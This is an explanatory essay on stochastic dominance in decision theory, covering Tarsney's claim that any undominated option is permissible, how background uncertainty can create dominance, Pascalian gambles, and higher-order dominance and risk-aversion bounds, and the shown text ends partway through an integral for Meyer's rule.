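# The incompleteness of stochastic dominance and how to choose among undominated options

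## What stochastic dominance says and what it leaves unranked

Stochastic dominance is a way of comparing risky options, used in decision theory, economics, finance and statistics. One option stochastically dominates another when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Someone who knows only that more money is better than less can apply the test, without a view on how much better it is or how much risk is worth taking. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces forms of the idea back to 1932 and dates its wide adoption to 1969 and 1970. Because the test assumes so little, it leaves a great many pairs of options unranked, with neither dominating the other. Philosophers and economists disagree about what a rational agent may do in those cases.

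### Lotteries and cumulative probabilities

A lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, derive lotteries from states and acts. The world may be in any of several states, each with a probability, and an act leads to some consequence in each state. The probability of a consequence is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which the act leads to it. The lottery includes only these totals, not which state leads to which consequence.

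In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses two tickets on one toss of a fair coin to show why that omission matters. The Heads ticket pays one dollar on heads, the Tails ticket pays two dollars on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

| Chance of winning | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| at least nothing | 1 | 1 |
| at least one dollar | 0.5 | 0.5 |
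| at least two dollars | 0 | 0.5 |

One option *statewise* dominates another if its result is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Neither ticket statewise dominates the other, since the Heads holder does better by a dollar on heads and the Tails holder does better by two dollars on tails. But the Tails ticket does stochastically dominate the Heads ticket, since no entry in its column is lower and the last is higher.

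In symbols, option $O$ stochastically dominates option $P$ if and only if

$$\Pr(O \ge x) \ge \Pr(P \ge x) \text{ for every } x, \qquad \Pr(O \ge x) > \Pr(P \ge x) \text{ for some } x.$$

Textbooks usually state the condition using the cumulative distribution function, $F_O(x) = \Pr(O \le x)$, which is the probability of getting $x$ or less. Its curve rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases, and a lower curve is better because it means poor results are less likely. $O$ dominates $P$ when its curve is never above that of $P$ and is below it somewhere. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance in full. A second-order version ranks more pairs by assuming that the agent dislikes risk.

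Definitions of stochastic dominance differ slightly. The lecture notes in MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* require only that the first curve never run above the second, so every lottery dominates itself. Lecture notes from Princeton require the first curve to run strictly below the second everywhere between the lowest and highest outcomes, except perhaps at isolated points. By that definition, the other coin ticket doesn't dominate the Heads ticket, because their curves coincide from zero to one dollar, even though nobody who likes money could prefer the Heads ticket. Tarsney's definition, given above, avoids both oddities.

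### What every increasing utility function agrees on

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent can use it to rank lotteries by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning one dollar and 1.5 to winning two dollars. The Heads ticket then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the Tails ticket 0.75. A utility function is increasing if better outcomes always get higher numbers. An increasing function can otherwise have any shape, and its shape represents the agent's attitude to risk. For example, a curve that flattens quickly represents an agent who cares much more about getting something than about getting a lot.

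Two papers of 1969 brought the central theorem into economics, one by Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, the other by Hanoch and Levy, *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*. According to the theorem, one lottery dominates another exactly when every increasing utility function gives it the higher expected utility. (The expectations have to be finite, which they are whenever the outcomes have a highest and a lowest value.)

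One half of the proof comes from rewriting the difference in expected utility. Integration by parts, as in the Princeton notes, turns it into

$$E[u(O)] - E[u(P)] = \int u'(x)\,\bigl[F_P(x) - F_O(x)\bigr]\,dx,$$

where $u'(x)$ is the slope of the utility function at $x$. The integral adds up small steps along the scale of value. Each step contributes the utility gained by taking it, multiplied by the extra probability with which $O$ gets that far. If $O$ dominates $P$, the extra probability is never negative, and neither is the slope, so the sum comes out in favour of $O$ whatever the exact shape of $u$. With the coin tickets there are just two steps. The step from nothing to one dollar contributes zero, because both tickets reach it equally often, and the step from one dollar to two contributes half of whatever the second dollar is worth to the agent.

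For the other half, suppose that $O$ does not dominate $P$ because $O$'s curve is above $P$'s at some level $x^*$. The MIT notes then construct an agent who cares only about getting more than $x^*$, with utility 1 above that level and 0 at or below it. For this agent, the expected utility of a lottery is its chance of exceeding $x^*$, which is higher for $P$. This utility function is only weakly increasing because it is flat on either side of the jump, but giving the flat parts a very slight upward slope makes it strictly increasing, and the agent still prefers $P$.

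Economists took an interest in stochastic dominance because the theorem lets an adviser recommend a dominating investment over the one it dominates without knowing a client's taste for risk. Every client who prefers more wealth to less would agree with the recommendation.

### Crossing curves

Two lotteries with different probabilities stand in one of two relations. Either one curve stays at or below the other throughout, and there is dominance, or each runs below the other somewhere, and the curves cross. Where they cross, the threshold construction works in both directions: some increasing utility function favours the first lottery and another favours the second. Dominance therefore leaves the pair unranked. (Lotteries with identical curves are also unranked, but harmlessly, as they offer the same chances of the same things.)

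Another of Tarsney's examples is a choice between saving one life for certain and saving ten lives with probability 0.5. The certain option has the better chance of saving at least one person (1 against 0.5), and the gamble has the better chance of saving ten (0.5 against 0). An agent whose utility is the number of lives saved takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 5 against 1. An agent who assigns a utility of 1 to saving one life and 1.5 to saving ten takes the certain option, which has an expected utility of 1 against 0.75. Both agents prefer saving more people to saving fewer, and that is the only preference dominance takes into account.

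A higher average is thus not enough for dominance, though it is necessary when the averages are finite, because dominance requires a higher average for every increasing function of the outcome, including the outcome's own value. The dominating lottery's worst outcome also cannot be worse than that of the lottery it dominates, so a gamble with a small chance of paying nothing does not dominate a guaranteed dollar, even if it almost certainly pays a billion dollars.

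The best case can also block dominance. Saving a thousand lives for certain does not dominate saving 1,001 lives with probability 0.01, because only the long shot offers any chance of saving the extra life. An agent who assigns a utility of 0 to saving no one would prefer the long shot only if they valued that extra life more than 99 times as much as the first thousand together. Such a utility function is bizarre, but the theorem covers every increasing utility function, including this one.

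In another, less lopsided example from Tarsney, the smaller rescue saves ten lives with probability 0.51, the larger rescue saves a thousand with probability 0.50, and both otherwise save no one. The smaller rescue is one percentage point more likely to save at least ten people. But for every number from eleven to a thousand, the larger rescue has a 0.50 chance of saving at least that many people, while the smaller has no chance. The curves cross, so dominance does not rank the pair.

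### Forbidding dominated options and permitting all the rest

Almost everyone who writes about rational choice accepts that an agent should not choose a dominated option. Tarsney's formal argument for this principle uses the fact that a lottery does not specify which states produce which outcomes. If the Tails ticket paid its two dollars on heads instead of tails, its lottery would be the same, but it would pay more than the Heads ticket on heads and the same on tails. If rationality forbids taking an option that is worse in some state and better in none, and if permissibility depends only on the options' lotteries, then rationality also forbids taking the Heads ticket when the original Tails ticket is on offer.

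The principle does not presuppose expected utility theory. Tarsney points out that the theory's best-known rivals, which drop one or more of the standard axioms, also satisfy dominance. Objections mainly concern special cases. Lauwers and Vallentyne reject the principle for gambles without finite expectations, and Schoenfield, like Bales and colleagues, rejects it for some gambles over incomparable outcomes. Neither objection applies to a choice between rescues with a definite number of survivors.

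Tarsney goes much further with the *sufficiency claim*, which holds that an option is rationally permissible if and only if it is undominated, meaning that no other available option stochastically dominates it. The widely accepted principle only rules out dominated options, so it can be combined with a further rule for choosing among the rest, such as saving the most lives on average. Under the sufficiency claim, there are no further rational requirements. Tarsney calls the view radically revisionary. He names one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski, but finds him somewhat equivocal between this view and a still more permissive one.

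Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls the proposal absurd and suspects that academic incentives favour eye-popping claims over modest ones. Sempere keeps dominance as a back-up for when expected values fail. They fail in the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n$ if that takes $n$ tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Adding 1 to every prize leaves the expected value infinite, so expected values can't rank the two games, but the improved game dominates the original. Someone can accept that use of dominance and still insist on expected values wherever they exist.

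The long shot at 1,001 lives counts against the view, though the remark about incentives does not. Alone, the sufficiency claim permits an agent to pass up saving a thousand people for a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,001. Tarsney does not welcome such results. He thinks a complete theory should favour the larger rescue over the smaller, and he hopes to recover that verdict from background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about value that the choice does not affect. Such uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise would not.

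### Permissive rules and preferential gaps

Sempere also describes the proposal as leaving an option's choiceworthiness undefined whenever neither option dominates. This is a stronger claim than the sufficiency claim. Tarsney uses "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option given the facts, and each possible outcome has a definite amount of it. He claims that an agent may rationally choose either of two undominated lotteries.

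A rule is permissive if it allows several options without counting them as equally good. The agents who follow it may or may not have settled preferences among those options. A driver can firmly prefer one of two roads to work even though the traffic code allows both. Similarly, one agent can always prefer the larger rescue and another always the smaller, each with a complete set of preferences, while both obey the sufficiency claim.

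For a single pair of options, the sufficiency claim is exactly as permissive as orthodox theory. The standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern require an agent to maximise the expectation of some utility function, but they leave its shape open. Tarsney notes that, given a fixed ranking of outcomes, an agent can satisfy those axioms while preferring $O$ to $P$ if and only if $P$ does not dominate $O$. The two views differ when they are applied to several choices together. An agent might prefer saving one life for certain to saving ten lives with probability 0.5. If both probabilities are halved, expected utility theory requires the agent to prefer saving one life with probability 0.5 to saving ten with probability 0.25, because both expected utilities are also halved (with the utility of saving no one set at 0). The sufficiency claim allows the agent to switch to the ten lives, since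 neither option dominates the other in either choice.

A preferential gap, by contrast, is a state of an agent who neither prefers one of two options to the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent judges the options equally good, so any improvement to one should make the agent prefer that option, whereas a gap can survive a small improvement. An agent whose preferences matched stochastic dominance exactly would have a gap between every pair of options whose curves cross. The sufficiency claim permits such preferences but does not require them. The difference matters in practice because agents with gaps may be open to a series of trades, each allowed by their preferences, that leaves them with something worse than they could have kept.

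When stochastic dominance leaves two options unranked, the reason may also be that an observer doesn't know the person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish models in which the preferences themselves are incomplete from models that lack information about the person. In the second kind, an option is "necessarily preferred" when it is preferred under every set of preferences compatible with what the modeller knows. If the modeller knows only that the person maximises the expectation of an increasing utility function, necessary preference between distinct lotteries is the same as stochastic dominance. The investment adviser is in this position, and a client may know which fund to buy even when dominance doesn't rank the funds.

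Whether people's preferences really have gaps is partly an empirical question. Cailloux and Destercke cite experiments in which people's preferences change with how the question is asked. One experiment compared a complete clean-up of a polluted beach, at $750,000 a year, with a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the two, 48 percent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 had to supply a figure that would make the two equally attractive, and only 12 percent of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. They conclude that people often lack a clear preference between options. But the result is also consistent with people forming a definite preference each time, using a method that depends on the question.

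The beach programmes are hard to compare because cleanliness and cost are different kinds of good. In the rescues, every outcome can be ranked: saving a thousand people is better than saving ten, which is better than saving no one. The lotteries go unranked because ranking the outcomes does not determine how much probability of a good result is worth giving up for some probability of a better one. A utility function would determine that, but stochastic dominance does not use one.

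Conversely, stochastic dominance can rank two lotteries even when some of their outcomes are incomparable. In a case that Tarsney takes from Caspar Hare, $a^+$ is slightly better than $a$, and $b^+$ is slightly better than $b$, but neither $a$ nor $a^+$ is comparable with either $b$ or $b^+$. One lottery gives $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, and the other gives $a^+$ or $b^+$ with equal probability. Both have the same chance of an outcome at least as good as $a$, and the same chance of one at least as good as $b$, but only the second has any chance of one at least as good as $a^+$. The second lottery therefore dominates the first.

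## The choice between saving ten lives and saving a thousand

The smaller rescue saves 5.1 people on average and the larger saves 500. The sufficiency claim still permits either choice, because the smaller rescue is one percentage point more likely to save at least one person.

If saving no one has utility 0, an agent who maximises expected utility would choose the smaller rescue only if saving a thousand people had less than 1.02 times the utility of saving ten. The other 990 people together would have to matter less than a fiftieth as much as the first ten. Even if the thousand were a million, neither option would dominate, because the curves would still cross. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The sufficiency claim is timid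 in this sense when applied to the rescues alone.

Stochastic dominance also permits reckless choices, such as taking a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving a thousand for certain, even though the gamble saves only about ten people on average.

### What a complete theory should condemn

Tarsney himself raises the objection that a complete theory of choice must rule out both the smaller rescue and the long shot. He stipulates that only saving lives matters, that saving more is always better, and that every life counts equally. He thinks some theory must then favour the larger rescue, "wherever we place it on the disciplinary org chart".

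The demand needs limits, because Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. So a critic who condemns every timid choice, whatever the odds, has to accept recklessness or non-transitivity. The objection is stronger if it concerns only cases like the two above, where the better option has at least an even chance of success.

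In reply, Tarsney first points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory are no stricter than stochastic dominance about any single pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which Tarsney wrote with Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill, makes the same point about utilitarians, for whom an outcome with twice the total welfare need not have twice the utility.

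A theory implies that the smaller rescue is wrong only if it fixes the scale of value in advance, for example by counting lives, and requires agents to maximise expected value on that scale. Tarsney calls this primitive expectationalism. The usual defence is that over an endless series of independent gambles, the policy with the highest expected value almost certainly comes out ahead. But no one faces an endless series, and Tarsney reports a general consensus that such long-run arguments fail.

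Orthodox decision theorists therefore cannot reject the sufficiency claim for permitting the smaller rescue without also rejecting their own axioms. This does not show that choosing the smaller rescue is reasonable. An orthodox theorist can also leave attitudes to risk to ethics and expect ethics to rule out a utility function on which the additional 990 lives hardly count. Under the sufficiency claim, however, nothing beyond stochastic dominance can make the smaller rescue irrational. Tarsney therefore needs another way to rule it out, and he uses background uncertainty.

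### Methuselah and his box

In Tarsney's example of Methuselah's Choice, Methuselah is the only sentient being who ever exists, and he will make only one choice. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a gamble that gives him 1,500 happy years with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 150 years, but neither option stochastically dominates the other. Tarsney finds it obvious that Methuselah may take either.

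Methuselah's Box adds a random number, generated after Methuselah has chosen. He receives that many extra years of life, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel out, so a gain of 1,500 and a draw of −2,000 leave him with 500 unhappy years. The number comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 years. This distribution has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides.

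The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total. The table shows his chances for four totals, calculated from the distribution, with unhappy years as negative numbers.

| Chance of a total of at least | 100 years for certain, plus box | Gamble on 1,500 years, plus box |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 years | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| 100 years | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 1,500 years | 43.5% | 43.7% |
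| 10,000 years | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Without the box, Methuselah had a good argument for the certain option, because it guaranteed him at least a hundred happy years. With the box, neither option guarantees him a hundred happy years, and the gamble is slightly more likely to provide at least that many. The same is true for any other number of years. Tarsney concludes that Methuselah now has to take the gamble.

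He then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who can either do as much good as 100 happy years for certain or take a 0.1 chance of doing fifteen times as much. Her uncertainty about all the welfare in the universe that her choice does not affect replaces the box. A utilitarian does not care whose years they are or where they are lived, so if Methuselah must take the gamble, Alice must too.

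### How the background creates dominance

Background uncertainty, in Tarsney's sense, must be independent of both the agent's choice and the chosen option's outcome. The total value is the background value plus the value the option yields. His simplest illustration compares doing nothing with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. Without background uncertainty, the gamble does not dominate doing nothing, since a life may be lost.

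With a background, the gamble can raise the agent's total to at least any given $x$ if the background alone falls short of $x$ by two lives or less. It can lower the total below $x$ if the background alone exceeds $x$ by less than one life. The gamble is equally likely to succeed or fail, but the range in which it can help is twice as wide as the range in which it can hurt. It therefore improves the chance of reaching $x$ unless the background's average probability density is at least twice as high in the narrower range as in the wider one. This cannot happen at any $x$ if the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of three lives, so the gamble then dominates.

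Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem generalises the argument. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the probability that $O$ alone yields at least $x$, minus the probability that $P$ does. Write $\Delta^+$ for the size of this difference where it favours $O$, and $\Delta^-$ for its size where it favours $P$. Then $O$ dominates $P$, background included, if

$$\frac{\int \Delta^+(x)\,dx}{\int \Delta^-(x)\,dx} > r,$$

where $r$ is the largest factor by which the background density changes between two points no further apart than the best and worst outcomes.

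For the rescues, the larger has an advantage of 0.50 at each of the 990 levels from eleven to a thousand, and the smaller has an advantage of 0.01 at each of the first ten. The ratio is 495 to 0.1, or 4,950. In his own calculations Tarsney uses a Laplace background with mean zero and density

$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{2\rho}\,e^{-|x|/\rho}, \qquad \rho \approx 166.9 \text{ lives},$$

which makes the agent 95 percent confident that the background lies between −500 and 500 lives. Over a distance of a thousand lives this density changes by a factor of at most 400. Since 4,950 is greater than 400, the larger rescue stochastically dominates the smaller. The certain thousand dominates the long shot by an even wider margin, with a ratio of 99,000 against a factor only slightly above 400.

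So an agent with this much background uncertainty is not permitted to choose the smaller rescue, because it is a dominated option. This conclusion relies only on the ordinary principle against choosing dominated options, not on the sufficiency claim or the rule of maximising the average. Anyone who accepts that principle has to accept the conclusion, whatever their attitude to risk.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently reached a similar result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, using uninsurable risks to wages and house prices as examples of background risk. They show that such risk can be strong enough to make an option with a higher average first-order dominate one with a lower average. Tarsney takes from their work that adding background risk never destroys existing dominance and never makes an option with a lower average dominate one with a higher average.

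### Small chances of saving thousands

Tarsney is drawn to the sufficiency claim mainly because it lets agents decline gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, which he calls Pascalian after Pascal's wager on an infinite reward. The claim would lose this advantage if background uncertainty always made dominance agree with averages. To see how far the two agree, he varies the gamble that costs one life or saves two. The new gamble still costs a life with probability 0.5, but it saves two lives only with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. In the Pascalian version, it saves two thousand lives instead of two. The table gives the value of $p$ above which each gamble beats doing nothing, using figures from version 8 of his paper, dated August 2020. The Cauchy distribution in the last column has much heavier tails than the Laplace but the same 95 percent interval.

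| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Higher average | Dominates, Laplace background | Dominates, Cauchy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.25 | above about 0.2523 | above about 0.2597 |
| 2,000 | above 0.00025 | above about 0.0030 | above about 0.0095 |

For the modest gamble, the probability at which stochastic dominance requires taking it is almost the same as the probability at which the average favors it. For the Pascalian gamble, the first probability is twelve times the second. With $p$ at 0.003, the Pascalian gamble saves 5.5 lives on average, but dominance still permits the agent to refuse it. Heavier tails widen the gap between the two probabilities in this case.

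Tarsney also proves that some probabilities are too small for dominance, however many people could be saved. Suppose an agent can either save a few people for certain or take a long shot at saving an astronomical number. The long shot cannot dominate if its probability is below a threshold, which is roughly the number of people the agent could save for certain divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of its middle half). With ten people to save and a range of a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a hundred million, and it hardly changes as the number of people the long shot could save increases.

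The threshold is very low, and Tarsney thinks the more natural worry is that avoiding dominated options will require too much. In one of his examples, an agent can either save a hundred people for certain or reduce by one in a billion the probability of a catastrophe that would end humanity's future, with $10^{52}$ future lives at stake. If the interquartile range is well above $10^{11}$ lives, saving the hundred people is probably forbidden. Tarsney regards this as a discovery about what reason requires, because he thinks the case for avoiding dominated options is stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles. This view is consistent, but it means the sufficiency claim frees an agent from Pascalian demands only when the probabilities are extremely small or the agent is fairly sure how much value there is elsewhere.

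### When the agent is sure about everything else

Methuselah's Choice involves no background uncertainty, and Tarsney accepts that both options are permissible. By the same reasoning, he has to permit the smaller rescue when nothing else of value is uncertain. This is uncomfortable because he did not include background uncertainty among the conditions under which a complete theory should favour the larger rescue.

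With a Laplace background, a small amount of uncertainty is enough for dominance. The larger rescue dominates once the scale exceeds about 2.5 lives, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence that the background lies within about eight lives of its centre. The certain thousand dominates the long shot once the scale exceeds about a fifth of a life. Even an agent who cares only about one village would normally be less certain than that about how the village will fare.

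The shape of the distribution matters more. Suppose an agent is certain that the background lies between −500 and 500 lives. The smaller rescue then gives a better chance of a total of at least −490. Adding ten lives is enough to reach that total even from the worst possible background, and the smaller rescue is more likely to add at least ten. The same argument works for any finite bounds, however far apart, so an agent with a bounded background is always permitted to choose the smaller rescue. A normal distribution has no bounds, but its tails become steeper further out, and it never produces dominance here either. With a standard deviation of a thousand lives, the smaller rescue keeps an advantage only at totals nearly 400 standard deviations below the mean. That advantage would not count under a test that tolerates small violations, such as almost stochastic dominance.

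Tarsney therefore has to argue that a reasonable agent's background has tails at least as heavy as the Laplace distribution's. With thinner tails, he says, the agent would have to consider one hypothesis about the total value of the universe vastly more probable than another that differs by a single unit, despite having no evidence to distinguish them. He also points out that a probability distribution cosmologists have proposed for the volume of a finite universe has a tail much heavier than exponential. Finally, he says that an agent unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates, and that the average has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among them.

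That last observation guarantees the tails, but not dominance in a particular case. Suppose an agent spreads 99.9 percent of their confidence evenly between −500 and 500 lives and gives the remaining 0.1 percent to Tarsney's Laplace distribution. The tails are now exponential, yet the smaller rescue remains undominated, because the density drops too sharply at −500. The Laplace share would have to be about 0.8 percent before the larger rescue dominated. For agents who care about the whole universe the point is academic. Nobody knows whether the average welfare of all the animals that have ever lived is positive or negative, and Tarsney puts the interquartile range at a billion lives or more. (He leaves open what happens if the universe is infinite.)

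For agents with narrower concerns, he argues that a possibility should get probability zero only if it is impossible a priori or, perhaps, observation has directly contradicted it. This principle would rule out bounded backgrounds, but he admits that it is controversial and does not defend it. Without the principle, the objection still applies to an agent who cares about a limited group of people and is certain that their welfare lies within definite limits.

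Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives such an agent a different reason to prefer the larger rescue. He argues that each decision belongs to a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to maximize expected value throughout that series. Ten smaller rescues can never save more than a hundred people, while ten independent larger rescues save at least a thousand unless all ten fail, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. But the series of larger rescues does not dominate the series of smaller ones either, since it is still slightly more likely to save no one. Zhao's argument relies on a limit to reasonable risk aversion, but the sufficiency claim imposes no such limit. The argument also does not apply to Methuselah, who chooses only once.

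### Duties that depend on distant value

On Tarsney's view, whether an agent must take a risk to save lives can depend on the agent's uncertainty about sentient beings in distant galaxies, whom no one here will ever affect. He admits that this is strange. Only the uncertainty matters, not the amount of value in those galaxies, because adding a fixed amount of background value shifts every option's probability distribution equally and leaves dominance unchanged.

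Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers this kind of dependence a severe problem. He defines fanaticism as the thesis that for any modest guaranteed value and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guarantee. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let the ranking of options depend on remote events that the choice does not affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He names Tarsney among those who appear to reject fanaticism simply because it is counterintuitive. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, discusses a related argument from "strange dependence on space and time", which he attributes to Beckstead and Thomas.

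The difficulty is easier to see if Methuselah's Box shows its number before he chooses. The number is then a fixed amount added to both options, so neither option dominates and he may take the hundred certain years. He knows in advance that seeing the number, whatever it is, would leave him free to choose either option, yet he must take the gamble while the number is hidden. Similarly, an agent who learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains would become free to choose the smaller rescue.

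Tarsney has to answer that before the box opens, the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of every total, and the total is all he cares about. This is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the principle against dominated options, as nearly everyone in the debate does. The hidden number constrains expected utility theorists as much as it does Tarsney. Someone who maximises a finite expected utility must switch to the gamble at some of the possible numbers, because if they preferred the hundred certain years at every number, averaging over the numbers would favour a dominated option.

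The two positions differ once Methuselah knows the number. A critic who wants the same verdict with and without the box has to say that Methuselah must take the gamble even when he is alone in the universe with one choice to make. That position needs a rule about how much risk to accept for how much gain. Maximising the average is such a rule, but it also requires taking the Pascalian gambles that Tarsney wants to leave optional.

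Tarsney's treatment of the rescues is still somewhat unsatisfactory. Most people who condemn the smaller rescue would point to the 990 others who might have lived, and they would say the same if they knew everything about the distant galaxies. Tarsney reaches their verdict in nearly all realistic cases, but he makes it depend on ignorance that has nothing to do with those 990 people. His later work may narrow the claim. His publication list (Tarsney 2025) includes a forthcoming paper, *Expected Value, to a Point*, whose subtitle refers to moral decision-making under background uncertainty, whereas the earlier paper offered stochastic dominance as a general decision theory.

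## Ranking more pairs by assuming risk aversion

Background uncertainty does not help rank options for an agent who is certain about everything their choice does not affect, so the sufficiency claim still lets them choose either rescue. An older method from economics ranks more pairs by assuming something about the agent's attitude to risk. One option first-order dominates another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function, however strange. Excluding some of the strange functions makes this condition easier to meet, so more pairs can be ranked.

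### Second-order dominance

An agent is risk-averse if they never prefer a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. In expected utility theory this means that their utility function is concave, so that each extra unit of value adds no more utility than the unit before. One lottery second-order dominates another when every increasing, concave utility function gives it at least as high an expected utility. Caballé and Esteban (2002), in *Stochastic Dominance and Absolute Risk Aversion*, credit Hadar and Russell, together with Rothschild and Stiglitz, with the equivalent test on the cumulative curves. $O$ second-order dominates $P$ if and only if

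$$\int_{-\infty}^{t}\bigl[F_P(x)-F_O(x)\bigr]\,dx \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The difference in brackets is $O$'s advantage in the chance of getting more than $x$. First-order dominance requires that this advantage is never negative. Second-order dominance requires only that its running total, starting from the worst outcomes, is never negative. So $O$ can have a worse chance of exceeding some high level if it has a large enough advantage at lower levels. The advantage at lower levels at least makes up for the shortfall because a concave function is never steeper at a higher level than at a lower one.

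The table gives the running totals for the two pairs of options that Tarsney thinks a complete theory should rank.

| Running total up to | Certain thousand over the long shot at 1,001 | Larger rescue over smaller rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lives | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| 11 lives | 10.89 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 lives | 990 | 494.9 |
| 1,001 lives | 989.99 | 494.9 |

The probability of saving at least a given number of lives is 0.99 higher with the certain thousand than with the long shot for every number from 1 to 1,000, and 0.01 lower for 1,001. The running total of these differences stays well above zero, so the certain thousand second-order dominates the long shot, and no risk-averse agent would choose the long shot over it.

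Second-order dominance still does not rank the two rescues. The larger rescue does not dominate because it is more likely to save no one, which makes its running total negative at the start, and a single negative total is enough to prevent dominance. The smaller rescue does not dominate either, because the final total is positive for the larger one. The final total always equals the difference between the two averages, so a lottery with a lower average never second-order dominates one with a higher average.

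When two lotteries have the same average, second-order dominance ranks them by risk. Moss's lecture notes *Increasing Risk* list three equivalent descriptions of the riskier lottery, taken from Rothschild and Stiglitz. No risk-averse agent prefers it, it results from moving probability from the middle of the other lottery to the tails, and it has the same distribution as the other lottery with random noise added.

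### Third and higher orders

Third-order dominance also assumes that the slope of the utility function falls more and more slowly as outcomes improve (the third derivative is not negative). Economists call an agent with this kind of utility function prudent. Such an agent would rather face an unavoidable risk when things are otherwise going well than when they are going badly. The test is to add up the running totals. This second sum must never be negative, and the dominating lottery must have at least as high an average as the other.

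An example from *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds* (Meyer, Richardson and Schumann, 2009) shows what the extra assumption achieves, although the paper uses it for another purpose. Lottery X pays 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each. Lottery Y pays 3 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. Both have an average of 2 and the same variance. The running total of X's advantage is 0.25 at 1, zero at 2, −0.25 at 3 and zero again at 4, so neither lottery second-order dominates the other. But the running sum of those totals never falls below zero, so X third-order dominates Y. Most of the risk in X is above the average, where a prudent agent minds it less.

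Fourth-order dominance also assumes that the fourth derivative is not positive. Economists call this temperance, and it means that having to bear one risk makes an agent less willing to bear a second, independent one. Each higher order adds a condition on the sign of the next derivative, and the signs alternate. All of these conditions reflect a preference for combining something bad with something good over having the bad things come together.

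None of these orders ranks the rescues. The larger rescue cannot dominate because it has a 0.50 chance of saving no one, against 0.49 for the smaller, so its first total is negative and stays negative however many times we sum. The smaller rescue cannot dominate because a straight-line utility function satisfies all the conditions on higher derivatives, and an agent with that function prefers the larger rescue for its higher average.

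Even imposing every condition at once does not help. Caballé and Esteban report that a lottery is better for all agents whose derivatives alternate in sign exactly when it is better for every agent with utility $-e^{-sx}$, where $s$ is a positive number. These agents prefer the lottery with the lower expected value of $e^{-sx}$, which is

$$0.49 + 0.51\,e^{-10s}\ \text{ for the smaller rescue}, \qquad 0.50 + 0.50\,e^{-1000s}\ \text{ for the larger}.$$

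When $s$ is 0.1, the two numbers are about 0.68 and 0.50, so the agent prefers the larger rescue. When $s$ is 1, they are about 0.49 and 0.50, so the agent prefers the smaller one. These agents differ in how risk-averse they are, and none of the orders limits how risk-averse an agent can be.

### Meyer's limits on risk aversion

The usual measure is absolute risk aversion, due to Arrow and Pratt:

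$$r(x) = -\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)}.$$

Absolute risk aversion is the proportional rate at which the slope of the utility function falls as $x$ increases. An agent with utility $-e^{-sx}$ has an absolute risk aversion of $s$ at every value of $x$. If $s$ is 0.1 per life, each life adds about a tenth less utility than the one before.

In 1977 the economist Jack Meyer proposed a rule, called dominance with respect to a function, that sets a lower and an upper bound on $r(x)$ and requires agreement only among agents whose $r(x)$ stays between them. Robison and King (1978), in *Specification of Micro Risk Models for Farm Management and Policy Research*, describe the older rules as special cases of Meyer's. First-order dominance allows any value of $r(x)$, and second-order dominance allows any value from zero upwards. Under Meyer's rule, the bounds can be so close together that they almost pick out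 a single utility function.

Robison and King wanted a range because exact utility functions are hard to establish. In a farm management class, they had students rank three risky choices directly, then derive their own utility functions and rank the choices again by expected utility. Only 2 of the 11 students who finished got the same ranking both times.

To apply Meyer's rule, one looks for the agent within the bounds who is least favourable to an option. If even this agent prefers the option, so do all the others. For the larger rescue the search is short. Its advantage in expected utility is

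$$0.50\int_{10}^{1000}u'(x)\,dx \;-\; 0.01\int_{0}^{10}u'(x)\,dx.$$

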